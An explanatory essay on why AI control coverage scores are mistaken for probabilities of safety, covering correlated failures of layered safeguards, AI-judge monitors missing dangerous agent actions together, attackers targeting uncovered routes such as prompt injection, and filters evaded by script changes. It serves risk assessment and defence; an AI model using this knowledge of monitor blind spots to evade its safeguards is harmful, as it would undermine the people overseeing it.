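# When control coverage scores are mistaken for estimates of how likely an AI system is to be safe

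## What these scores count and what a probability of safety would state

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence keep lists of safeguards, which risk managers call controls. Examples include filters on a model's output, limits on the files it can open, staff training, and a procedure for switching the system off. A control coverage score is the share of listed controls that an organisation has in place, or the share of listed threats against which it has at least one control. Companies report these scores to boards, customers and regulators. A risk probability, by contrast, is the chance that a defined harm occurs in a defined system over a defined period. Both can appear as percentages, and a director who mistakes a coverage score of 92% for a 92% chance of safety may approve a system whose risk nobody has estimated.

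Suppose the director finds this line in a quarterly report to the board: "92% of AI controls implemented." From that line alone the board cannot tell

- which list the security team used, how long it is and who chose the items;
- what earns a tick (a written policy, a setting that someone switched on, or a safeguard that testers attacked and failed to break);
- which controls make up the missing 8%;
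- how old the evidence is;
- how often the controls stop what they exist to stop;
- which harm the team had in mind, how often the system meets situations that could cause it, and over how many months.

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a template for documenting any measure, with fields for its scope, formula, evidence and date. A board with a completed template would know what the team counted, but not how well the controls work or how much harm to expect.

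### Counts, points and levels

The international risk management standard ISO 31000 defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". A note to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Control*, adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A safeguard that fails is therefore still a control, and anyone counting controls will include it unless they count only those proven to work. A control's effectiveness is the proportion of harmful events it stops under stated conditions. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish measures of implementation from measures of effectiveness. The percentage of systems with up-to-date patches measures implementation, while a five-year chart of the share of security incidents caused by badly configured access controls measures effectiveness.

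The simplest coverage score is the percentage of controls on a list that a company meets. For example, version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix, published by an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A company that meets 227 of them scores 92%. Its score would be the same whether the 20 it lacks all concern human resources and business continuity or include the control against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that makes a model ignore its instructions.

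A coverage score depends on which controls are on the list as well as how many are met. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its matrix with AIUC-1, another set of AI requirements, and found that AIUC-1 fully covers 28% of the matrix's controls and does not cover 42% of them (104 controls) at all. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those 104, on matters such as physical security and staffing, to older security standards. So a company that does everything in AIUC-1, and nothing else, could report 100% on AIUC-1 and roughly 28% on the matrix. If it removed the 97 controls from the matrix as out of scope, its matrix score would rise to about 46% without adding any safeguard.

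Checklist completion is the share of required items that someone has marked as done. *What Good AI Governance Looks Like and How To Prove It*, from the consultancy Crowe, recommends tracking one such figure, the percentage of AI systems with completed risk assessments, model cards or ethics reviews. A completed assessment counts the same toward this percentage whether or not it found a serious danger.

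Some schemes weight the items. Microsoft's Compliance Manager, which scores a customer's progress through a list of recommended actions, gives 27 points for a mandatory action that prevents a problem, 9 for a preventive action that depends on users' cooperation, and 3 or 1 for actions that detect or correct problems. If a list has one 27-point action and nine 1-point actions, a customer who completes only the nine small ones has finished 90% of the list but earned 25% of the points. Even without weights, the result depends on whether the scheme averages percentages or pools the items. In Microsoft's own example, one subscription has completed 0 of 1 resource and another 1 of 2. Microsoft averages 0% and 50% and reports 25%, while pooling the three resources would give 33%. Microsoft warns customers not to read Compliance Manager's recommendations as a guarantee of compliance.

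Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, US defence contractors assessed at the middle of three certification levels start with full marks and lose 5, 3 or 1 points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage could result from not meeting it. Scores can fall below zero. Requirements that do not apply count as met. Temporary deficiencies also count as met if the contractor has a proper plan for them and shows progress. A contractor can therefore hold a perfect score with a known weakness unrepaired. The rule accurately describes the score as a measurement of "implementation status".

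A maturity level is a rank on an ordered scale that describes how established an organisation's practices are. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out the scale for the yearly security evaluations of US federal agencies that the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires. The levels are ad hoc (1), defined (2), consistently implemented (3), managed and measurable (4) and optimized (5). An agency at level 3 carries out its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work. Level 4 is the first to include such measures, and the White House budget office regards it as effective security.

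### Averaging the levels

Under the same rulebook, inspectors average the levels. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that evaluators were still using it for the twelve months to March 2026. In the rulebook's worked example, an agency, here called Agency A, has ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 on five metrics, which average 3.60. For comparison, an invented Agency B has no reliable record of the software it runs.

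| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | 4 | 5 |
| Hardware inventory | 4 | 4 |
| Software inventory | 3 | 1 |
| Integration of risk management | 3 | 4 |
| Automated view of risk | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.60** | **3.60** |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest level | 3 | 1 |

The two agencies have identical averages, even though an agency cannot patch software it does not know it has. Weighting the metrics separates them only slightly. The budget office has been piloting a formula that gives double weight to "foundational" metrics, which include the three inventories. Applied to these five ratings alone, the formula gives Agency A 3.61 and Agency B 3.56.

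A second difficulty is that, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, the 3 in "level 3" stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value outside the assessment. The step from 1 to 2 may therefore not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that one could relabel five ordered levels as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. With those labels, Agency A averages 12.4 and Agency B 18.0, so B, the agency with the gap, looks better. With the labels 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10, in the same order, A averages 8.6 and B 7.4, so B looks worse. Which agency looks better depends on the choice of labels, and nobody based that choice on evidence.

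The levels in one AI maturity model cover unequal ranges of points. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, ask evaluators to judge up to 60 statements such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues caused by our AI systems". Evaluators mark each statement low, medium or high on three criteria, for one, two or three points per criterion. A total of 3 points is level 1, 4 or 5 is level 2, 6 or 7 is level 3, 8 is level 4 and 9 is level 5. Evaluators can then average the levels by theme. Dotan and colleagues call the scoring inherently subjective and expect that organisations might not know how to interpret an aggregate.

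Any average lets a high mark in one place offset a low mark in another, so Agency B's problem remains even if averaging ordinal scores is valid. The median, which is a legitimate statistic for ranks, hides the gap just as well. Syiem and Velloso describe a nearly century-old dispute over averaging, in which some researchers hold that totals built from many ordinal answers behave well enough for ordinary statistics, though most agree that single items do not.

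Real profiles can be this uneven. FedScoop reported that the US Small Business Administration reached level 5 for incident response in fiscal 2025, while six domains, including access management and continuous monitoring, were at level 2 and three were at level 3. The unweighted average of the ten domains is 2.6. An agency with six domains at level 3 and four at level 2 would have the same average with no domain above level 3. Some auditors publish a count instead. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) reports level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics, a count that doesn't show the levels of the other six.

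In the federal scheme, inspectors judge effectiveness themselves and are not bound by the average. CISA instructs them to look at incidents, penetration tests and the practical effect of weak controls, beyond their "mere presence or absence". This safeguard works for someone who has the whole file, but a board member may see only the 3.60.

### The four parts of a risk probability

Nobody can give the probability that a system is safe without first defining what counts as unsafe. A usable statement specifies the harm, the system, the conditions of use and the period. For an insurer's claims assistant, it might read: "The probability that version 4 of the assistant shows one customer's medical records to another customer between 1 January and 31 December is below 1 in 1,000, if customers reach it through our website and it can read the claims database but not change it."

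Each part affects the number. A different harm, such as wrongly refusing a valid claim, needs its own estimate. A new version of the model is a different system, and permission to send e-mail is a different condition of use. The period is easy to overlook. If the chance of a leak is 1% each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 expresses how much risk the insurer will accept, so it can't be worked out from data about the assistant.

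Unlike that sentence, "92% of AI controls implemented" doesn't specify a harm or a period. An analyst who wanted the probability would start from two quantities that a count of controls doesn't measure: exposure (how often the assistant faces situations or attacks that could cause a leak) and the proportion of those that get past the controls.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A leak of 10,000 medical files is more severe than a leak of one, whatever the chance of either. International standards often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood, a definition ERA also reproduces. Schroeder and colleagues caution that neither likelihood nor impact alone shows how much a measure matters to an organisation. A "high risk" label on a dashboard may reflect either severity or likelihood.

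Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true. It matters most in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The insurer's engineers might be 70% confident that the assistant's annual probability of a leak is below 1 in 1,000. The 70% describes their evidence about the assistant, not the assistant itself. Most of the overall risk can come from the possibility that the claim is false. Suppose the annual probability of a leak is 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.6%, which is about sixteen times the figure in the claim.

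### Ranking well without being a probability

Systems with higher coverage may be safer than systems with lower coverage. If so, the score has discrimination, the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. To read the 92% as a probability, we would also need calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress that a model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse.

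Ten hypothetical AI systems have coverage scores of 90%, 91% and so on up to 99%. Over one year, the five with the lowest scores each suffer a data leak and the other five suffer none. The scores rank the systems perfectly, because every system that leaked scored lower than every system that did not. But a reader who took each score as the probability of a year without a leak would put the systems' chances of a leak at between 1% and 10%. Those chances add up to 0.55, so the reader would expect about 0.55 systems to leak on average, when in fact five did.

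Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a medical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model scored 0.91 on a measure of ranking, where 0.5 means no ability to rank and 1 means a perfect ranking. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the score at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But an estimate of 80% would become 0.8%, far below the 10% at which clinicians often consider more extensive surgery, and women with cancer would get the wrong operation.

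People who build predictive models check discrimination, or how well a model ranks cases by risk, more often than calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a discrimination result and only 36% with a calibration result. Coverage scores are usually reported without either. Testing either property requires records of whether the harm occurred and how many cases it could have occurred in. A calibration plot then compares the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies.

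### What coverage scores are good for

The scores can still be useful. Jack Freund, a specialist in quantifying cyber risk, defended them in a 2021 article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers. Freund accepts that a maturity rank is not a valid measure of how much an organisation stands to lose, but objects to colleagues who disparage such work. Freund thinks control counts and maturity ranks are worth having if people use them to answer "the right questions".

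One such question is which controls are missing. A list makes these easy to notice, which matters because a missing control cannot stop anything. Schroeder and colleagues write that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, because these record what exists and what needs improvement. The pattern of marks across a profile can also be informative. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company with high marks for governance and low marks for identifying, measuring and managing risks may have written policies that it largely does not carry out. Seeing such a pattern requires the separate marks, so the people who fix the problems should get the full profile even if the board sees only the total.

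Scores also help managers assign work. Microsoft offers its points partly to help decide which action to take next, and under the rule in eCFR, a contractor must have a plan of action for every unmet requirement. A rise in a score over time is meaningful as long as the list and the marking rules stay the same.

A completion figure is most useful for checking whether someone kept a promise. If a developer promised to test every model before release, a completion figure of 92% means that it released 8% of its models without the promised testing.

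## Why equal coverage can go with very different risk

The insurer's claims assistant could show one customer's medical records to another by several routes. Someone might hide instructions in an uploaded document, or an employee might connect the assistant to the wrong folder. To estimate how many leaks a route will cause in a year, an analyst multiplies its exposure (the number of attempts a year, including accidents) by the share that get past the controls. If 20 uploaded documents a year contain hidden instructions and the controls stop 95% of them, the analyst expects one leak a year by that route.

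The total for the system adds up the routes and includes an allowance for any that nobody thought of:

expected incidents = sum over listed routes of (exposure × share that passes the controls) + incidents by unlisted routes

A coverage score fixes neither the exposure of any route, nor the share that passes a control, nor the size of the last term.

To find the probability of at least one incident in a year when N are expected, we can divide the year into a very large number of short intervals, each with the same tiny chance of an incident. If incidents are independent, meaning one doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of getting through every interval safely is e^(−N). The chance of at least one incident is therefore 1 − e^(−N). With one expected incident a year, that is 63% rather than 100%, because some years will have two or more incidents and others none.

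Incidents may come in bunches, for example when one attacker finds a weakness and uses it ten times in an afternoon. If every incident belonged to a bunch of ten, one expected incident a year would mean one bunch every ten years on average. The chance of a year with any incident would fall from 63% to about 10%, but each year with incidents would have at least ten.

### Two systems with nine controls out of ten

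In this invented example, two systems each have exactly ten routes to harm, all known, and a control on nine of them.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage score | 90% | 90% |
| Attempts a year on each covered route | 1 | 1 |
| Share of those attempts that the control stops | 99% | 80% |
| Attempts a year on the uncovered route | 0.1 | 5 |
| Expected incidents by the nine covered routes | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 |
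| Expected incidents by the uncovered route | 0.1 | 5 |
| **Total expected incidents a year** | **0.19** | **6.8** |
| **Chance of at least one in a year** | **17%** | **99.9%** |

Someone who read the 90% as a probability of safety would put each system's chance of an incident at 10%, which is too low for System 1 and far off for System 2.

Most of the difference comes from the uncovered route. If System 2 had System 1's excellent controls but still faced five attempts a year on that route, it would expect 5.09 incidents, and its chance of at least one would still exceed 99%. If it kept its mediocre controls but faced only 0.1 attempts on that route, it would expect 1.9 incidents, and its chance of at least one would be 85%. Its owners would therefore waste most of the money they spent on improving the nine controls they already have.

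A system with a higher score can also have a higher risk. A third system has controls on all ten routes, so it scores 100%. If each route gets one attempt a year on average and each control stops 80% of attempts, the system will have an average of two incidents a year. Its chance of at least one incident in a year is 86%, about five times that of System 1.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often put more than one control on a route, hoping the second will catch what the first lets through. The two controls' separate failure rates are not enough to work out what share gets past both.

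Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so 1% get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through. If the second catches everything the first misses, none do. When the safeguards miss shares p and q, the share that both miss is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies them to confidence in safety arguments. For a route with 100 attacks a year, the two safeguards could allow anywhere from zero to ten incidents. Narrowing that range requires running both safeguards on the same attacks, because testing each one alone doesn't show how much their misses overlap.

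The more layers there are, the more the result depends on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, the same as for one technique. In an exploratory analysis based on argument rather than failure records, Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed methods of training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could defeat them. They judge that the three cheapest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses, yet a checklist would credit a developer who used all three with three safeguards.

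A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several controls at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from India, where a filter on user input and a filter on model output may both be unable to read Telugu written in another script. A harmful request written that way would then pass both. Multiplying the two filters' miss rates for English would greatly understate the risk.

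Nuclear engineers have long estimated the size of this effect from records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the US method, which is to count the failure events in which two similar components failed from the same cause and divide by the total number of failure events. For one class of motor-driven pump, the result is about 1.1%. If each pump in a pair fails on one demand in 1,000, independent failures would disable both on one demand in a million. With a shared cause behind 1.1% of failure events, both fail on roughly one demand in 47,000, about twenty times as often. Even this industry is running short of data. Its database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and only 13 for 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make.

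Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other, then ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates implied fewer than 130 if failures were independent. The shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there.

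In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Among 48 programs they found 429 joint failures, where independence predicted 115. Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131, but if failures had been independent, the average would have been less than one. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of hundreds.

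Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for safeguards on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The test set included 560 proposed actions that a safeguard should block. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of fixed rules that match text patterns.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
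|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

So the second judge cut the misses by half rather than nine-tenths, while the rules and the judge missed actions almost independently of each other. Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. On a stricter definition of a miss, an extra pack of rules cut the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that groups of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions by itself, did catch a few of those. But the near-independence of rules and judges may not hold elsewhere. On a set of cases from outside the project, where every safeguard did badly, the overlap between their misses was about midway between independence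 and complete overlap.

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors moved exactly together. Those models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

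Tests can reveal strong dependence quickly, as Knight and Leveson's did, but ruling out dependence is much harder when failures are rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million runs, and testers would need several times that many runs to check the prediction. For similar reasons, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

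### Attackers who look for the gap

The calculation for System 1 treated exposure as fixed, regardless of which routes had controls. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an employee connecting the wrong folder, but an attacker may search for a route without a control.

System 1 faces a total of 9.1 attempts a year. If attackers discover the open route and make all their attempts there, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.19 to 9.1 a year, which is more than in System 2 as originally described. System 1's coverage is still 90% because the system itself hasn't changed.

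Against such attackers, the value of a control depends on which other gaps remain. When two routes are open, closing one raises the score from 80% to 90% but does not reduce expected incidents, because the attackers use the other. Closing the second route with a control that stops 99% of attacks adds the same ten points to the score and cuts expected incidents from 9.1 to 0.09.

Most attackers are less well informed than this. They may not know where the gap is, or the open route may cost too much to use. But they can try again. If a control has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A control's effectiveness also depends on who is attacking and how. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the same safeguard let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. Yang's test set contained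 no attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns against relying on the results where such attackers exist.

### Controls that weaken after a change

After testing its controls, the insurer may update the model, connect a new tool or offer the assistant to a different group of customers. Suppose an update halfway through the year reduces the effectiveness of System 1's nine controls from 99% to 90%. They would let through an average of 5.5% of attempts over the year. The total number of expected incidents would rise from 0.19 to about 0.6, and the chance of at least one from 17% to 45%. The count of controls would not change, because all nine would still be in place.

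The drop can be far larger. Yang's fixed rules missed 6% of the dangerous actions in the part of a test set that their developers had used to find and fix gaps. The rules missed 53% in another part, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas they did not target.

A company may not know about a change. For part of the experiment, Yang requested one version of a commercial model as a judge but received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. A company that buys its safeguards as an online service and keeps no such record could go on quoting test results for a model it no longer uses.

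### Hazards missing from the list

Coverage is a fraction of the items on a list, so a hazard that nobody listed doesn't change the score, but it can still account for most of the risk. If System 1 has an eleventh route that its engineers haven't thought of, with one attempt a year and no control, expected incidents rise from 0.19 to 1.19 and the chance of at least one rises from 17% to 70%.

When the engineers discover that route and add it to the list, coverage falls from 90% (9 out of 10) to 82% (9 out of 11). The system is as dangerous as before, but its owners are better informed. A manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to prefer the shorter list.

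Combinations of hazards are easy to miss. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an engineer splits a safety argument into two parts, one for each hazard. The engineer needs a third part for both hazards occurring together, and perhaps another for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a claim that needs its own evidence. In the insurer's case, useful evidence would include the proportion of past leaks that came by a route not on the list at the time. If that proportion were a third, an allowance of zero for unlisted routes would be hard to defend.

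### When higher coverage does imply lower risk

The relation between coverage and risk is simplest when every route is alike. Suppose there are ten routes with one attempt a year on each, no unlisted routes, and controls that all stop 99% of attempts. The expected number of incidents a year is 10 × (1 − 0.99 × coverage), and each extra control reduces it by the same amount.

| Coverage | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one |
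|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.08 | 88% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 66% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |

Here the score ranks systems perfectly, but a system with 90% coverage has only a 34% chance of a year without an incident. If there were ten attempts a year on each route instead of one, that chance would fall to about 1 in 50,000 at the same coverage.

Routes need not be identical for more coverage to mean less risk. A system with a higher score cannot have more expected incidents than another if

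- it has every control that the other has, as well as the extra ones;
- each route, listed or not, sees no more attempts than in the other system;
- on every route, the controls taken together let through no larger a share of attempts;
- the unlisted routes are no less well protected.

Its risk is strictly lower if the extra controls also stop some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Yang's extra rules would have raised a count of controls without meeting this condition, because they caught nothing new.

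An added control can also break one of the conditions. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy sometimes makes a system less reliable, because it adds components that can fail. If the insurer starts storing every conversation so that staff can review them, it gains a control but also creates a collection of medical records that someone could steal. Staff may check the assistant's answers less carefully once they know a filter is checking them too. Attackers who find one route closed may move to another, which breaks the second condition.

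The insurer's engineers can look for most of these effects when they compare one system before and after adding a control, because they know what they added and can run the same tests twice. But two companies with scores of 85% and 92% probably differ in their customers, their models and the quality of their controls, and either could be safer.

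## How a score comes to be read as a probability

Some buyers of security software seem to treat a coverage score as a measure of how safe they are. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes a catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. Companies that sell attack-detection software advertise the percentage of those techniques that their products cover, counting a technique as covered if the product has at least one detection rule for it. For *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues spoke to staff at a company that assesses cyber risk. The staff had noticed that their own customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

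That is the closest thing to a documented case of the misreading, but it is second-hand and doesn't show how many customers made the mistake. In the slides for a talk on the study, Virkud and colleagues warn that people could misinterpret the metric as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure", but they don't attribute this reading to any customer.

A survey that Virkud and colleagues cite doesn't show that anyone mistook coverage for a probability. In 2020, McAfee, a security company, and the University of California, Berkeley surveyed security leaders at 325 companies in the UK, the US and Australia. Virkud and colleagues write that 57% of respondents used ATT&CK to evaluate the efficacy of the security products they had deployed. McAfee's own announcement says more narrowly that 57% used it "to determine gaps in deployed security solutions", which is a proper use of a coverage list.

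### From the assessor's notes to the board

Directors rarely see an assessor's notes. In this invented example, the result of one assessment of the insurer's claims assistant passes through five documents.

| Document | What it contains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's notes, March | 28 listed controls for version 4: 3 not applicable, 2 missing, 23 in place. Testers attacked 9 of the 23, and all 9 held | |
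| Spreadsheet | 23 ticks and 2 crosses | Evidence quality: which ticks rest on tests |
| Manager's summary | "92% of controls in place" | Denominator: 25 controls, after the removal of 3 |
| Dashboard, September | "AI controls: 92%", in green | Scope and date: version 4, in March |
| Board paper | "AI safeguards effective" | The score itself |

At each step someone shortened the document for a busier reader. The manager could have used the same notes to report that the insurer had 82% of the listed controls (23 of 28), or that 36% of the applicable ones had withstood an attack (9 of 25). If the insurer switched to version 5 in June, the September dashboard describes a system that customers no longer use.

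Scores are also usually reported without saying who assigned them. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), human experts and five AI models rated the risk in the same 18 questions, which were based on the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security safeguards. The humans mostly gave ratings of 3 to 5, and the models 1 to 3. A company's reported risk could therefore fall just because it replaced its human assessors with AI models.

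Scores from AI safety tests lose their context in similar ways. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five such tests and found that the method of marking a model's answers affected the safety estimate more than the choice of questions did. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which method produced it. The scope of the test is often lost too. Testers often reach a model through its programming interface, while the public uses a website or app that may also search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that an organisation relying on such a test cannot know whether the system its users get is as accurate as the one tested, or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

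### Answering an easier question

Lost context explains why a director can't work out the probability from the board paper, but not why the director would believe that the paper contains one. Attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead, may explain that belief. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) proposed it as the common process behind many errors of judgement. According to Kahneman's Nobel lecture, it happens when the quantity in question doesn't come readily to mind but a related one does. The person maps the related quantity onto the scale of the first, normally without realising it.

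A coverage score fits this description well. The insurer's dashboard doesn't show the assistant's exposure or how well its controls work, so a director can't use it to estimate the chance of a leak. It does show a coverage score of 92%, which is related to safety and is already a percentage, so the director can read it as a probability without converting it.

Kahneman describes a close analogue, an experiment by Tversky and Koehler. Participants estimated the probability that the home team would win each of 20 basketball games. Later they rated the strength of the teams on a scale that gave the strongest team 100. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.99. This doesn't prove that anyone made an error, because stronger teams do win more often.

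Another of Kahneman's examples does show an error. Graduate students in psychology read a character sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The researchers had told them the sketch came from a school-age personality test of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mostly on how many students each field has. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, yet their ranking almost exactly matched (correlation 0.97) the ranking of a separate group, who had judged only how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each field.

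The order of information can encourage substitution. When researchers asked college students how happy they were with life and then how many dates they had been on in the last month, the answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. A board paper that puts the coverage score just above the request for approval may have a similar effect.

Kahneman also considers the less worrying explanation that people sometimes understand a question differently from the person who asked it. A director who calls the assistant "92% safe" may mean only that the company has done 92% of what it planned. If so, a clear definition of the score would remove the confusion. A definition would do less to prevent substitution, because the students who ranked Tom W.'s fields made that error despite knowing enough statistics to avoid it.

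### Percent signs, colours and verdicts

Forecasts often come as percentages, so a coverage score of 92% looks like a forecast. The ends of the coverage and probability scales also seem to match, so a reader can easily take 0% coverage to mean certain harm and 100% to mean certain safety. Writing the same score as "23 of 25 controls" lets a reader see that it is a count. An average maturity level of 3.60 doesn't look like a probability, but a reader is more likely to mistake it for one after someone has turned it into a colour or a verdict.

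Colour-coding a coverage score adds a judgement that the number doesn't contain. In workplace safety, teams often place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, people generally consider a hazard in a green cell tolerable, and organisations often state the meanings of red and green as clear-cut rules, although the preferred practice is to treat them as indicators. A green coverage score therefore suggests that the risk is tolerable, even if whoever chose the colour only checked that the score was above 90%.

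Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people using coloured matrices preferred to spend effort on moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. If a dashboard turns green at 90%, readers with a similar bias would rather raise a score from 89% to 91% than fix a more dangerous gap elsewhere.

A report that says only "effective" omits even the missing 8%, and readers have to supply their own idea of how likely failure is. Research on certificates and labels suggests that such verdicts don't always increase readers' trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews studies in which a seal of approval increased trust in online shops and others in which labels, including labels for AI, had no effect. It discusses a theory that a label raises trust only in a product that people don't already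 find trustworthy enough.

### Experiments with readers

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 UK adults. In the first, 1,426 people saw two invented flood risks, either on one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph. People who saw the standard matrix correctly answered an average of 6.8 out of 8 simple questions, such as which risk was more likely. But they averaged only 7.6 out of 18 on questions that asked them to compare the sizes of risks or of reductions in risk, about the same as people who had read the paragraph (7.2).

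The scale caused difficulty because its likelihood levels looked evenly spaced, but each stood for a range about five times as high as the one below. A board member can likewise read "level 3" or "92%" correctly and still misjudge how much risk it represents.

Even the format of a true probability can change decisions. Pighin and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between a certain loss and a gamble. People chose differently depending on whether the same chance was written like "1 in 20" or like "5 in 100". The effect disappeared when one option was much better than the other.

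These experiments are only analogous to the misreading of coverage scores, because their participants judged basketball games, floods or gambles. No controlled study seems to have shown managers or directors a coverage score and asked them for the chance of harm. *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making* (2023), a review of research on how boards oversee cybersecurity, found a clear need for work on how best to communicate cybersecurity risks.

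Researchers could adapt the Tom W. experiment to test whether directors substitute coverage for risk. They could show directors the coverage scores and attack results of ten AI systems, chosen so that those with the highest coverage failed most often under attack. One group of directors would rank the systems by how complete their safeguards were, and another by the chance of a serious incident within a year. If the two rankings matched, the directors would be making that substitution. If the second ranking followed the attack results, they would be giving the coverage score little weight.

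### Readers who discount the score

Many specialists already give such scores little weight. MITRE advises users not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist of techniques to cover. When Virkud and colleagues showed their findings to one of the software companies they had studied, its technical and marketing staff already knew that high coverage and good detection could conflict. Forrester, which advises technology buyers, calls the results of MITRE's product tests "informative but not determinative" and tells customers not to buy anything based on them alone. In McAfee's survey, only 49% of respondents were highly confident that their products would detect the techniques in ATT&CK's cloud computing catalogue.

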